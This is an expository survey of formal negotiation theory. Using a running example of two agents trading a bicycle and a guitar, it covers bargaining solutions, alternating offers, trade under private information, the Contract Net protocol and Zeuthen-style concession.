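# Formal models of negotiation and agreement over resource exchange among autonomous agents

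## Basic terms for agents, resources and agreements

Automated negotiation is the study of how agents reach agreements and how to build software that can negotiate. In this literature, an agent is a program, person or organisation that chooses its own actions and has its own preferences. When agents own different things, they can often all gain by trading, but they first have to agree on terms and then deliver what they promised. Researchers in economics, artificial intelligence and logic have built formal models of each step. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001) explain in *Automated Negotiation* that autonomous agents need to negotiate because none can simply command another, so an agent that wants something has to make an offer worth accepting.

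### A trade between two agents

Ana owns a bicycle and Ben owns a guitar. Ana values the bicycle at 4 and the guitar at 6. Ben values the bicycle at 7 and the guitar at 2. Each values owning both items at the sum of their two numbers, and owning neither at 0. Ana and Ben could equally be two programs trading computing time for data.

A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. An allocation lists which agent holds which resources. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, add the condition that every resource has exactly one holder, so agents cannot split or share a resource such as a bicycle. With two resources and two agents, there are then four possible allocations.

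| Allocation | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps what they own | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| They swap | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Ana holds both | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ben holds both | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A deal is a single proposed exchange that moves the agents from one allocation to another. Endriss and colleagues write it as a pair (A, A′), where A is the allocation before the exchange and A′ is a different allocation after it. The swap is a deal, and so is Ben giving Ana the guitar for nothing. An exchange counts as a deal even if nobody would agree to it. Whether anyone would agree depends on what the agents can get without the deal.

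An agent's outside option is what it gets if the negotiation fails. Here Ana would keep the bicycle (4) and Ben the guitar (2). A deal is individually rational if it leaves no party worse off than its outside option. The swap is individually rational because Ana moves from 4 to 6 and Ben from 2 to 7. Ben's gift is not, because he would drop from 2 to 0. Definitions differ slightly on whether an agent may break even. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* requires only that no agent lose, while the model with money by Endriss and colleagues requires every agent whose holdings change to be strictly better off.

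An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Keeping the original items is not efficient, because the swap makes both agents better off. The other three allocations in the table are efficient, including the one in which Ben has nothing, because any change from there takes something away from Ana. So Pareto efficiency rules out waste, but an efficient allocation can still be grossly unfair. Only the swap is both efficient and individually rational. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the set of deals with both properties the negotiation set. In larger problems this set usually contains many deals, and the agents disagree about which one to choose.

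If Ana valued the guitar at 3 instead of 6, the swap would still raise the total from 6 to 10, but she would refuse because her own value would fall from 4 to 3. No other reallocation helps both of them either, so keeping the original items becomes Pareto efficient even though a higher total is available.

A side payment is money or other transferable value that one agent gives another to make a deal acceptable to the recipient. The swap alone would leave Ana with 3, but she needs at least 4. If Ben adds a payment of p, Ana ends with 3 + p and Ben with 7 − p. Ben needs at least 2, so p must be between 1 and 5. At p = 3, Ana has 6 and Ben has 4, a gain of 2 each.

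Endriss and colleagues state the general rule with a payment function, which gives each agent i an amount p(i), positive for agents that pay and negative for agents that receive, with all the amounts adding up to zero. Agent i accepts a deal when

u_i(A′) − u_i(A) > p(i),

that is, when its gain in utility exceeds what it pays. For Ben this reads 7 − 2 > 3, and for Ana 3 − 4 > −3. Both hold.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a party's outside option as the best option available elsewhere if it leaves the negotiation. This may differ from the status quo. If a shop offers Ana 5 for the bicycle, she will no longer accept a payment below 2 from Ben, so the range of acceptable payments shrinks from 1–5 to 2–5, even if she never visits the shop.

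The "Total" column in the table assumes that the agents' utilities share a common unit, which the other columns do not require. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derives utilities from an agent's choices between gambles, which fix the numbers only up to a change of scale. Doubling all of Ana's numbers would describe the same preferences. It would not affect individual rationality or Pareto efficiency, because both compare each agent only with itself, but it would change a sum across agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore list a common unit of utility among their assumptions. Nash observes that money can serve as this unit when each agent's utility rises roughly in proportion to the sums at stake, and the example assumes that it does.

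### Which agreement, in what form, and whether the agents keep it

An agreement is an exchange or a set of promises that every party has accepted. Suppose Ana and Ben are about to make one. This raises three questions, which are answered using different tools.

Individual rationality does not determine which agreement Ana and Ben will reach, because any payment from 1 to 5 leaves both at least as well off as before. Within that range, Ana wants 5 and Ben wants 1. Bargaining theory offers principles for choosing a payment, the best known being Nash's solution, and research on protocols studies how agents reach an agreement by exchanging offers.

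Models also differ in how they record an agreement. "We swap, and Ben adds 3" does not specify who delivers first, by when, or what happens if the bicycle arrives with a broken wheel. Some models use a logical language to describe what each agent will give and what it requires in return. Others record the result as commitments, which are directed promises in which a debtor owes a creditor something once a stated condition holds.

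The agents may still not do what they agreed. Suppose Ana hands over the bicycle on Monday and Ben owes her the guitar and the 3 on Friday. By Friday Ben holds both items, which are worth 9 to him, but if he keeps the agreement, he ends with 4.

Most models study one of these questions and assume an answer to the others. Endriss and colleagues assume that a deal goes ahead whenever some acceptable set of payments exists, and leave aside how the agents settle on one. They warn that this assumption can fail, because an agent may lose a deal by hiding how much it wants it in the hope of a better price. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents keep their public commitments. Results from such models apply to real traders only to the extent that these assumptions hold.

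### Protocols and strategies

A protocol is the set of public rules that determine who may send which message and when, and what ends the negotiation. A strategy is an agent's private rule for choosing among the moves the protocol allows. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare the protocol to the rules of chess and the strategy to how a player decides on the next move.

Ana and Ben might adopt a protocol in which Ana names a payment first and they then alternate. An acceptance ends the negotiation with a trade, and a rejection of the sixth offer ends it without one. Ana's strategy is to ask for 5, come down by 1 each time, and accept anything from 2 upward. Ben's is to offer 1, go up by 0.5 each time, and accept any demand of 3 or less. The offers run 5, 1, 4, 1.5, 3, and Ben accepts the last. If Ben had been willing to pay at most 2, he would have rejected the 3 and offered 2, which Ana would have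 accepted. If Ana had also insisted on at least 2.5, she would have rejected the sixth offer and they would not have traded, even though any payment between 1 and 5 would have been better than no trade for at least one of them and worse for neither.

The protocol also defines what a message, or the absence of one, means. In a Dutch auction, the auctioneer calls out falling prices until somebody accepts. Jennings and colleagues point out that silence is a sufficient answer because it counts as a refusal under the rules.

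A protocol's designer usually does not control the agents' strategies, because different companies build the agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore look for stable protocols, under which no company gains by secretly giving its agent a strategy other than the recommended one. Jennings and colleagues note that in some auctions an agent can do no better than bid up to what the item is worth to it, whereas under less restrictive rules the agent with the better reasoning earns more.

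### Cooperative and self-interested agents

Cooperative agents work toward a shared objective, while self-interested agents each pursue their own utility, typically because they act for different owners. If Ana and Ben were two robots belonging to the same firm, the firm would care only about the total, and Ana would hand over the bicycle without payment because 10 is more than 6. With separate owners, she refuses unless she receives at least 1.

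Both cooperative and self-interested agents negotiate. Cooperative agents may need to exchange proposals because each knows things about its own situation that the others do not. Self-interest does change which standard of success makes sense. Zlotkin and Rosenschein put Pareto efficiency first and total utility second, arguing that no self-interested agent will accept less for itself merely to raise the total. Autonomous agents need not be selfish, however. Endriss and colleagues allow for agents that make their own decisions but follow rules they accepted on joining a community, such as a rule to help whichever member is worst off.

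### Binding and non-binding agreements

An agreement is binding when something other than the parties' goodwill enforces it, so that breaking it is either impossible or penalized. Defection is failing to do what one has agreed to do. On Friday Ben gains 9 − 4 = 5 by defecting. A court or marketplace that could reliably impose a penalty larger than 5 would make paying the better choice for him. If there is no penalty and Ben has no other reason to pay, Ana should expect him to defect, so she should keep her bicycle on Monday, and a trade worth 4 in total never happens.

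A non-binding agreement can hold if each party does better by keeping it. If Ben expects future trades with Ana that are worth more than 5 to him, and expects her to stop trading after a breach, he has reason to pay. Zlotkin and Rosenschein rule out this incentive by assuming that each negotiation has no effect on later ones. They therefore rely entirely on a separate assumption that designers build agents to keep explicit commitments, with monitoring and enforcement where necessary.

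In game theory, a game is cooperative if its players can rely on outside enforcement of their agreements, and non-cooperative if they cannot. The players may be equally selfish in both kinds of game.

### Specifying and verifying

To specify something formally is to state it in a language with exact rules of meaning, so that the statement is definitely true or false for any course of events. For example, the inexact statement "Ben pays when he gets the bicycle" might be formalized as "in every run in which Ana delivers the bicycle on day t, Ben delivers the guitar and pays 3 no later than day t + 4."

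Verifying a system means proving that it meets such a specification. One method, model checking, automatically searches all possible runs for one that violates the stated property. The trade between Ana and Ben has three possible runs: Ana does not deliver and nothing further happens, Ana delivers and Ben performs on time, or Ana delivers and Ben fails to perform. The third run violates the rule. Model checking finds this violation before any trade takes place, so the designer can change the order of delivery or add a penalty.

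Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, lists exhaustive checking of this sort among the main benefits of formal methods, along with unambiguous requirements and the ability to compare a system's behaviour with its specification while it runs. This comparison is called monitoring, and it means checking each event in an actual run against what the parties agreed. A proof covers only what the specification contains, so if Ana and Ben forgot to specify the condition of the wheels, a verified exchange can still deliver a bicycle with broken wheels.

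### Where the models came from

Economists studied bargaining long before programmers did. Binmore and colleagues recount that economists long thought the outcome depended on a vague "bargaining ability" that their theories could not describe, until Nash derived it from the preferences of two fully rational bargainers. Protocols and commitments came out of distributed artificial intelligence, a field that took shape around 1980 and studied how separate programs could divide up work. Its researchers later borrowed heavily from game theory. Zlotkin and Rosenschein thought this a fortunate match, because players in game theory fix their rules of behaviour before the game begins, which describes programs well but people poorly. Computing also brought a difficulty that economists had mostly ignored. As Jennings and colleagues explain, the number of strategies and interactions to consider grows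 exponentially, so an agent may have no practical way to calculate its best strategy. The methods for specification and verification come from the logic that computer scientists developed to prove programs correct.

For decades, negotiating programs mostly exchanged structured messages under rules their designers had fixed in advance. Agents built on language models, which are AI systems that read and write ordinary text, can haggle in plain sentences. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), these agents traded real belongings of the AI company's employees with no preset protocol. *BazaarBench* (2026) puts such agents in a simulated local marketplace where they can message other users, make offers and rate transactions.

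Free conversation lacks a protocol's rules for what counts as an offer or an acceptance. If an agent writes "I could probably do 3 if the tyres are good", it is unclear whether the other side can accept this as an offer and hold the agent to it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses a protocol for formal offers, separate from the conversation, so that a machine can read every offer, acceptance and rejection unambiguously.

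It is unclear how much of their buying people will hand over to such agents. In *Agentic AI*, Mousicos (2026) takes the success of Meta's agent Muse as a sign that consumers want software to make purchases for them. In *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, Sandle (2026) reports European research in which most consumers welcomed advice but were not ready to give an agent control of their money. When an agent only advises, a person still decides whether to accept and can notice vague terms or an unreliable seller. When the agent can accept and pay by itself, the protocol, the contract or the means of enforcement has to provide those checks.

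## What bargaining theory says two agents should agree on

Ana and Ben still have to settle on a payment between 1 and 5. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and proved that only one outcome meets them all. Rubinstein (1982) instead modeled two impatient agents who take turns making offers, and worked out what they would agree on. Both assumed that each agent knows the other's preferences. Without that knowledge, agents have reason to exaggerate, and some worthwhile trades fail.

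### Nash's conditions and the product rule

Nash's model describes a negotiation using only a feasible set S and a disagreement point d = (d1, d2). S contains every pair of utilities (u1, u2) that the agents could reach by agreement, and d is the pair they get if they do not agree. Nash assumes that S is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. This holds if the agents can agree to draw lots between any two deals and each agent values the draw at the probability-weighted average of its utilities from those deals.

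A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one point of S for every such problem. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out Nash's four conditions, or axioms, as follows:

- Pareto efficiency: the rule always picks a Pareto efficient outcome.
- Symmetry: if exchanging the two agents' positions leaves the problem unchanged, both get the same utility.
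- Scale invariance: measuring an agent's utility in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the rule still picks it.

Only one rule satisfies all four. Among the outcomes that give each agent at least its disagreement utility, it picks the one that maximises

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2).

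When Ana values the guitar at 3, she gains p − 1 from a payment of p, and Ben gains 5 − p. The product (p − 1)(5 − p) is largest at p = 3, where each gains 2. Nash showed that two bargainers who both measure utility in money always end with equal gains.

To prove this, we rescale the utilities so that d becomes (0, 0) and the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can then have u1 + u2 greater than 2. If one did, the line from (1, 1) to that point would also be feasible, and close to (1, 1) it would contain points with a product above 1. So S fits inside a larger symmetric set whose upper edge is the line u1 + u2 = 2. In that larger set, symmetry and efficiency leave (1, 1) as the only choice. Independence makes (1, 1) the choice in S as well, and scale invariance lets us restore the original units.

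Kıbrıs distinguishes between using such a rule to predict what rational agents will agree on, as Nash intended, and using it to decide what an arbitrator should recommend. An axiom may suit one use and not the other. The rule depends only on S and d, so it gives the same answer for a wage dispute and a territorial dispute with the same utilities, which some critics object to.

### Why risk aversion costs an agent

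Suppose that Ana and Ben divide one unit of computing time and get nothing if they fail to agree. Ana's utility equals her share x. Ben's equals the square root of his share, √(1 − x). Nash's rule maximises x√(1 − x), and setting the derivative to zero gives

√(1 − x) = x / (2√(1 − x)), so 2(1 − x) = x and x = 2/3.

Ana gets two thirds and Ben one third. Kıbrıs finds the same shares for a tariff negotiation with these utilities.

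The square root makes Ben risk-averse. He is indifferent between a certain quarter of the unit and an even chance of all of it, because both have a utility of 0.5. Ana would need a certain half to give up the same gamble. Ben's risk aversion weakens his bargaining position. At an equal split, Ana would accept almost a 2% risk of breakdown for an extra hundredth of the unit, since her utility would rise from 0.50 to 0.51. Ben would accept just under 1%, since his would rise only from 0.707 to 0.714. Ana can therefore hold out more credibly, and their risk tolerances become equal only when she has two thirds of the unit. Binmore and colleagues describe Zeuthen's 1930 concession principle, which rests on a comparison of this kind.

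An agent can exploit Nash's rule by misrepresenting its preferences. If Ben convinces everyone that his utility is linear, he gets half the unit instead of a third. Kıbrıs reports that an agent does best by declaring the least risk-averse version of its preferences, whatever the other agent declares. If both do so when dividing a single good, they split it equally. A company that builds a negotiating program would therefore have reason to make it look indifferent to risk.

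Risk aversion does not disadvantage an agent under every bargaining procedure. In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne (2009) found that an agent's greater risk aversion can leave its opponent worse off.

### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. Suppose Ana and Ben have linear utility and divide the unit equally, and a regulation then forbids Ben from taking more than half. Nash's rule still gives each of them half, even though that is now the most Ben could get and only half of what Ana could get.

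Nash's defence is that if two rational agents regard an equal split as fair when every option is open, they should be willing to set aside options they were not going to use. The objection is that these options were relevant, because half was a reasonable compromise for Ben partly because he could hope to get more.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposed a different solution, which Kıbrıs explains in terms of each agent's aspiration, the most the agent could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the gain it aspires to, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Under the new regulation Ana aspires to 1 and Ben to 1/2, so Ana gets 2/3 and Ben gets 1/3.

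The Kalai–Smorodinsky theorem replaces Nash's independence axiom with individual monotonicity. This axiom requires that an agent does not end up worse off when new options appear and the other agent's aspiration, the highest utility it could get, stays the same. Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the agents' utilities, violates this axiom. Suppose Ana and Ben can reach the utility pairs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), and any lottery among them. Nash's rule gives each agent 0.75. If an outcome worth 1 to Ana and 0.7 to Ben is added, the most Ben could get for any given utility of Ana's is at least as high as before, and both aspirations remain at 1. Yet Nash's rule selects the new outcome, because its product is 0.7 rather than 0.5625, and Ben drops to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises both agents to about 0.77.

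When Ana and a risk-averse Ben divide computing time, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule equalises x and √(1 − x), which gives Ana about 0.62 of the time and Ben 0.38. Ben's risk aversion still reduces his share, but less than under Nash's rule.

### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Rubinstein's model describes how the agents arrive at an outcome, which the axioms do not. Ana proposes a division of the unit. If Ben accepts, they carry it out and the game ends. If he refuses, he makes a counter-offer one period later, and they alternate with no deadline. A share received one period later is worth only δ1 times as much to Ana and δ2 times as much to Ben. These discount factors lie between 0 and 1, and a higher one means more patience.

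Many outcomes would be possible if agents believed every threat. Ben could threaten to refuse anything below 90%, and Ana would do best to give in. But if Ana offered him 60%, refusing would only hurt him. Rubinstein excludes such empty threats by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each agent's plan is its best choice at every point in the negotiation, including points the agents never reach.

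Let x be the share Ana keeps when she proposes and y the share Ben keeps when he proposes. Ana should offer Ben exactly what refusal would be worth to him, which is y one period later, or δ2y now. Ben should likewise offer Ana δ1x. So

1 − x = δ2y and 1 − y = δ1x.

Substituting one equation into the other gives

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2).

If both discount factors are 0.9, Ana keeps 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and offers Ben 0.47. If Ben refused, he could get 0.53 in the next period, but the wait would reduce its value to 0.9 × 0.53, which is also about 0.47. He has nothing to gain by waiting, so he accepts. Ana has no reason to offer more, and Ben would refuse less, so the later rounds determine the price even though they never take place.

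| Ana's discount factor | Ben's discount factor | Ana's share if she proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

In the last row Ana moves first and still gets barely more than a third, so patience matters more here than the first move.

No other equilibrium exists. Binmore and colleagues give a proof by Shaked and Sutton that bounds the agents' shares. Let m be the lowest share that Ana gets in any equilibrium when she proposes, and M the highest that Ben gets when he proposes. Ben will accept anything above δ2M, so m is at least 1 − δ2M. Ana will refuse any offer below δ1m, so M is at most 1 − δ1m. Together, these inequalities make m at least (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2). The same argument with highest and lowest exchanged shows that Ana's highest share is at most this number, so her share must equal it. Because this prediction is exact, researchers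 can also use it as a benchmark for testing how language models bargain.

This result depends on the details of the model. If the agents divide a dollar in whole cents and both discount factors exceed 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, because an agent loses less by waiting a round than by conceding one cent. Binmore and colleagues think that this seldom matters in practice, but it may matter more for programs that reply within milliseconds and lose almost nothing by waiting. With three agents who must all agree, any division can again be an equilibrium once the discount factor is at least 1/2. If each agent loses a fixed amount per round of delay instead of a fraction of its share, the agent that loses less per round takes everything when it proposes first.

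### When haggling leads to Nash's solution

The advantage of moving first shrinks as the agents exchange offers more quickly. Write each discount factor as δi = e^(−ρiτ), where τ is the time between offers and ρi is the rate at which agent i discounts the future. As τ approaches zero, Ana's share approaches

ρ2 / (ρ1 + ρ2).

If the daily discount factors are 0.9 for the first proposer and 0.8 for the other agent, the first proposer's share falls from 0.71 with daily offers to 0.68 with nearly continuous ones. As offers become more frequent, equally patient agents with linear utilities approach an equal split, which is also Nash's solution. Unequally patient agents approach a weighted Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the agents' gains after each gain is raised to a power proportional to 1/ρi, where ρi is that agent's discount rate.

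The equilibrium is more closely connected to Nash's original solution when the agents risk a breakdown instead of delay. Suppose that after each refusal the negotiation collapses with probability q, leaving both agents with nothing. As q approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches Nash's solution, whatever the agents' attitudes to risk. For Ana and the risk-averse Ben, solving the two indifference equations gives Ana 0.70 of the computing time at q = 0.1 and 0.67 at q = 0.01, close to her two-thirds share under Nash's solution.

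The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also the result of a game, devised by Moulin, in which agents first bid for the right to propose and lotteries then settle some of the outcomes. Binmore and colleagues doubt that this counts as bargaining in the usual sense. There is therefore more reason to use Nash's rule to predict what agents will agree on by trading offers, though this does not make it fairer for an arbitrator to recommend.

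Knowing the procedure also helps locate the disagreement point. If the shop's offer of 5 for Ana's bicycle replaces her disagreement utility of 4, Nash's rule raises Ben's payment from 3 to 3.5. In the alternating-offers model with equally patient agents and very short delays, the payment stays at 3. Ana already gets 6 from the deal, so her threat to leave for 5 is not credible. If the shop offered 7, Ben would have to pay 4 to match it. Binmore and colleagues conclude that an outside option matters only if it beats what the agent would get by bargaining. This result depends on the rule that an agent can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. If an agent can leave as soon as the other refuses its own offer, a threat that the offer is final may work.

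### What private information costs

So far Ana and Ben have known each other's preferences. *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite, 1989) gives an example of what changes when traders do not. A seller would accept $48 and a buyer would pay $52. If everyone knew this, a mediator could propose $50 and both would agree. But if the buyer thinks the seller might accept as little as $25, and the seller thinks the buyer might pay as much as $75, each may hold out for a better price and they may never trade.

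Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether better rules could prevent such failures. In their model, a seller owns one indivisible object, which the seller values at c and a buyer values at v. Each agent knows only its own value and treats the other's as a random draw. The draws are independent, and each has positive probability density throughout an interval. The two intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether trade is worthwhile. Both agents are risk-neutral, and each one's utility is its money plus the value of the object if it holds it. Each takes part only if it expects not to lose by doing so, and no outsider contributes money.

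Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the agents trade whenever v exceeds c and don't trade whenever c exceeds v. The theorem covers every procedure because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a designer could build a machine that takes both agents' reported values, computes what agents with those values would have done in that equilibrium, and carries out the result. If an agent could gain by lying to the machine, it could also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure, so the original behavior would not have been an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which agents report their values honestly.

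Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are both uniform on [0, 1]. A broker could ask for the values and, whenever v exceeds c, charge the buyer c and pay the seller v. Neither can improve its own price by lying, so both report honestly and every worthwhile trade takes place. But the broker loses v − c on each trade, which averages 1/6 over all pairs of values, including those that don't lead to a trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no fully efficient procedure can work with a smaller subsidy.

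Without a subsidy, the agents might use the split-the-difference double auction, which Chatterjee and Samuelson studied. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two. With uniform values, one equilibrium has these linear strategies:

ask = (2/3)c + 1/4 and bid = (2/3)v + 1/12.

The seller's ask is a best response to the buyer's bids, which are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If she raises her ask a by a small amount, she gains half the increase whenever trade still happens, which has probability proportional to 3/4 − a. But she loses trades with buyers whose bids were only just high enough, each worth a − c to her. The two effects balance when a − c = (3/4 − a)/2, which gives a = (2/3)c + 1/4. A similar calculation gives the buyer's bid.

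The buyer's bid reaches the seller's ask only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. With c = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the seller asks 0.45, the buyer bids 0.62, and they trade at 0.53. With c = 0.4 and v = 0.6, the seller asks 0.52 and the buyer bids 0.48, so they don't trade, although trading would have gained them 0.2 in total.

The difference z = v − c has density 1 − z for positive z, so the expected gains are the integral of z(1 − z). This is 1/6 over all worthwhile trades (z from 0 to 1) and 9/64 over the trades that take place (z from 1/4 to 1). The auction therefore achieves 27/32 of the possible gains, about 84%, even though only 9/16 of the worthwhile trades happen, because the trades that fail are those with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this uniform case no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised procedure has higher expected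 gains.

A profit-maximising broker who controls the only channel for trade would reduce the gains further. In the same uniform case, the broker's most profitable scheme allows a trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/2, which yields half of the possible gains.

Equilibrium is a demanding assumption here. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, points out that the double auction has many other equilibria, and that people facing a new game seldom reason their way to any of them. If each trader assumes the other picks a price at random, both bid too aggressively, and with uniform values they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. If each expects the other to bid this aggressively, both bid more cautiously and do much better than in equilibrium. The limit of 27/32 therefore does not apply to agents that do not play an equilibrium.

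The theorem also depends on its other assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and because no values lie between these two, a fixed price of 2 always produces it. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) shows that efficient trade can also become possible when an agent's utility is not simply the object's value plus money. Gresik and Satterthwaite prove that competition helps too. Under the best rules, the share of gains lost shrinks at least as fast as (ln T)/T², up to a constant factor, where T is an index of the number of traders. Private information is therefore less of a problem for a program that can deal with many buyers and sellers than for a pair negotiating alone.

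### Computation, many resources and performance

All these results assume that agents can work out their best choice. Nash assumed highly rational bargainers, and in one of his examples two people barter with nine household objects. Under the product rule, one of them trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, for gains of 12 and 5. A program can quickly check all 512 ways to divide nine objects between two people, but thirty objects can be divided in more than a billion ways. Nash also assumed that each person's value for a collection is the sum of the values of its parts. If objects complement or replace one another, an agent may need a separate number for every possible collection just to state its preferences.

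Private information adds to the difficulty. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, treat two agents negotiating over two assets as a minimal departure from the classical model. Even in this case, describing what each agent privately knows takes three numbers.

The models also assume that agents keep their agreements. In Rubinstein's game, an accepted offer takes effect immediately, so neither agent has time to back out, whereas Ben could back out before Friday's delivery.

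## Negotiation protocols and concession strategies for software agents

Nash's rule selects an agreement, but a negotiating program has to choose each message from those its protocol allows. Some protocols settle everything in one round of bids. Others let the agents move toward agreement over several rounds, so the designer also has to decide when an agent concedes and by how much.

### The Contract Net

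Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how a network of computers could share work without a central controller. A computer with a task to hand out becomes the manager for that task and invites the others to bid. The winner becomes the contractor. A contractor can split its task and invite bids for the parts, so one computer is often a manager and a contractor at the same time.

In Smith's example, a network of sensors tracks vehicles, and the computers exchange four main kinds of message:

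- Announcement: computer 25 broadcasts that it needs signal data. It briefly describes the task, limits bidding to computers with sensors in a certain area, lists what a bid must contain and sets a deadline.
- Bid: computer 42 replies with its position and a list of its three sensors.
- Award: computer 25 gives computer 42 the contract and specifies which two of the sensors to use.
- Report: computer 42 sends its results, either in instalments or all at the end.

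Managers and bidders choose each other. The computers with sensors bid to the nearest manager, because communication is more reliable over short distances, and each manager picks a set of bidders that covers its area. If nobody bids, the manager can ask for an immediate explanation. If the other computers are busy, it announces the task again later, and if none is eligible, it can relax its requirements.

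Smith left it to the user to program how computers rank tasks and bids. Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, points out that the protocol does not specify how much to bid either. A simple option is the marginal cost, the extra cost of adding the task to an agent's existing work. If a van has a 20 km round and one more parcel would make it 23 km, its marginal cost is 3 km. An idle van would have to drive 12 km for the same parcel. If both bid their marginal costs, the parcel goes to the first van, which needs less extra driving to deliver it.

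Smith could count on honest bids because all the computers were working on the same problem. If the vans belong to different firms and the manager pays the winner what it bid, the first van does better to bid 11 than 3. It has to guess the idle van's cost, and if it guesses too high, the idle van wins and drives 12 km unnecessarily. The manager can remove the incentive to overbid by paying the winner the second-lowest bid. The first van then receives 12 whether it bids 3 or 11, and it would lose the job by bidding above 12.

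Self-interest also causes problems after the award. Bids in Smith's protocol are binding, but a computer may have several bids outstanding and win several contracts, which it then works through in order. Because the protocol has no penalty for dropping a contract, a self-interested contractor could bid for everything, do the most profitable jobs and drop the rest.

Designers still use the Contract Net's messages. Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026), in *LLM-X*, built an exchange on which people's personal AI assistants could call for proposals and answer them. They tested it with scripted programs instead of language models. In two-minute runs under the loosest acceptance rule, the average delay rose from 1–3 milliseconds with five contractors to 5–7 with twelve, and the rounds ended after the last offer with no offer accepted. The tests therefore measure how well the exchange carries messages,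 not whether self-interested assistants would bid honestly on it.

### Monotonic concession and Zeuthen's strategy

The Contract Net has no counter-offers, so it is of little use to two agents that want to trade but disagree about the terms. For this case, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, proposed what later writers call the monotonic concession protocol. At each step, both agents propose a deal at the same time. An agent can only repeat its last proposal or make one that is worse for itself. The agents agree as soon as one of them offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If both repeat themselves in the same step, the negotiation fails. If the number of possible deals is finite, the negotiation must end in either agreement or failure.

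The protocol does not determine who should concede. Zlotkin and Rosenschein used a strategy based on the work of Zeuthen, in which each agent calculates

risk = (utility of own offer − utility of the other's offer) / utility of own offer,

and the agent with the lower risk concedes. If the two risks are equal, both concede. Utilities here are gains over the outside option, so a failed negotiation is worth 0.

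An agent's risk is the highest probability of breakdown it should accept to hold out for its own offer. If the other agent stands firm with probability p, holding out is worthwhile only if (1 − p) times the agent's utility from its own offer is at least its utility from the other's offer, so p can be no larger than the agent's risk.

Suppose Ana and the risk-averse Ben from the previous section divide ten hours of computing time in whole hours. If Ana gets h hours, her utility is h and Ben's is √(10 − h). When an agent concedes, it gives up just enough to make the other concede next.

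| Round | Hours Ana demands | Hours Ben offers her | Ana's risk | Ben's risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | Ben |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.59 | Ana |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | Ben |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.29 | Ana |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.13 | Ben |

In round 2, Ana would lose 8 of the 9 hours she is demanding if she accepted Ben's offer, so her risk is 8/9. If Ben accepted hers, his utility would fall from √9 = 3 to √1 = 1. His risk is 2/3, which is lower, so he concedes. If he offered 2 or 3 hours, his risk would still be lower than Ana's and he would have to concede again, so he offers 4. After round 6 he offers 7, and they agree.

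Seven hours is also the division that maximizes the Nash product. The product is 12.1 for seven hours, 12.0 for six and 11.3 for eight. To see why the strategy leads there, call Ana's offer a and Ben's offer b. Ana's risk is lower than Ben's when

1 − uA(b)/uA(a) < 1 − uB(a)/uB(b),

which rearranges to

uA(a) × uB(a) < uA(b) × uB(b).

The agent whose offer has the smaller product of the two agents' utilities concedes by making an offer with a larger product than the other agent's. The largest product among the current offers therefore keeps rising until no possible deal has a larger one.

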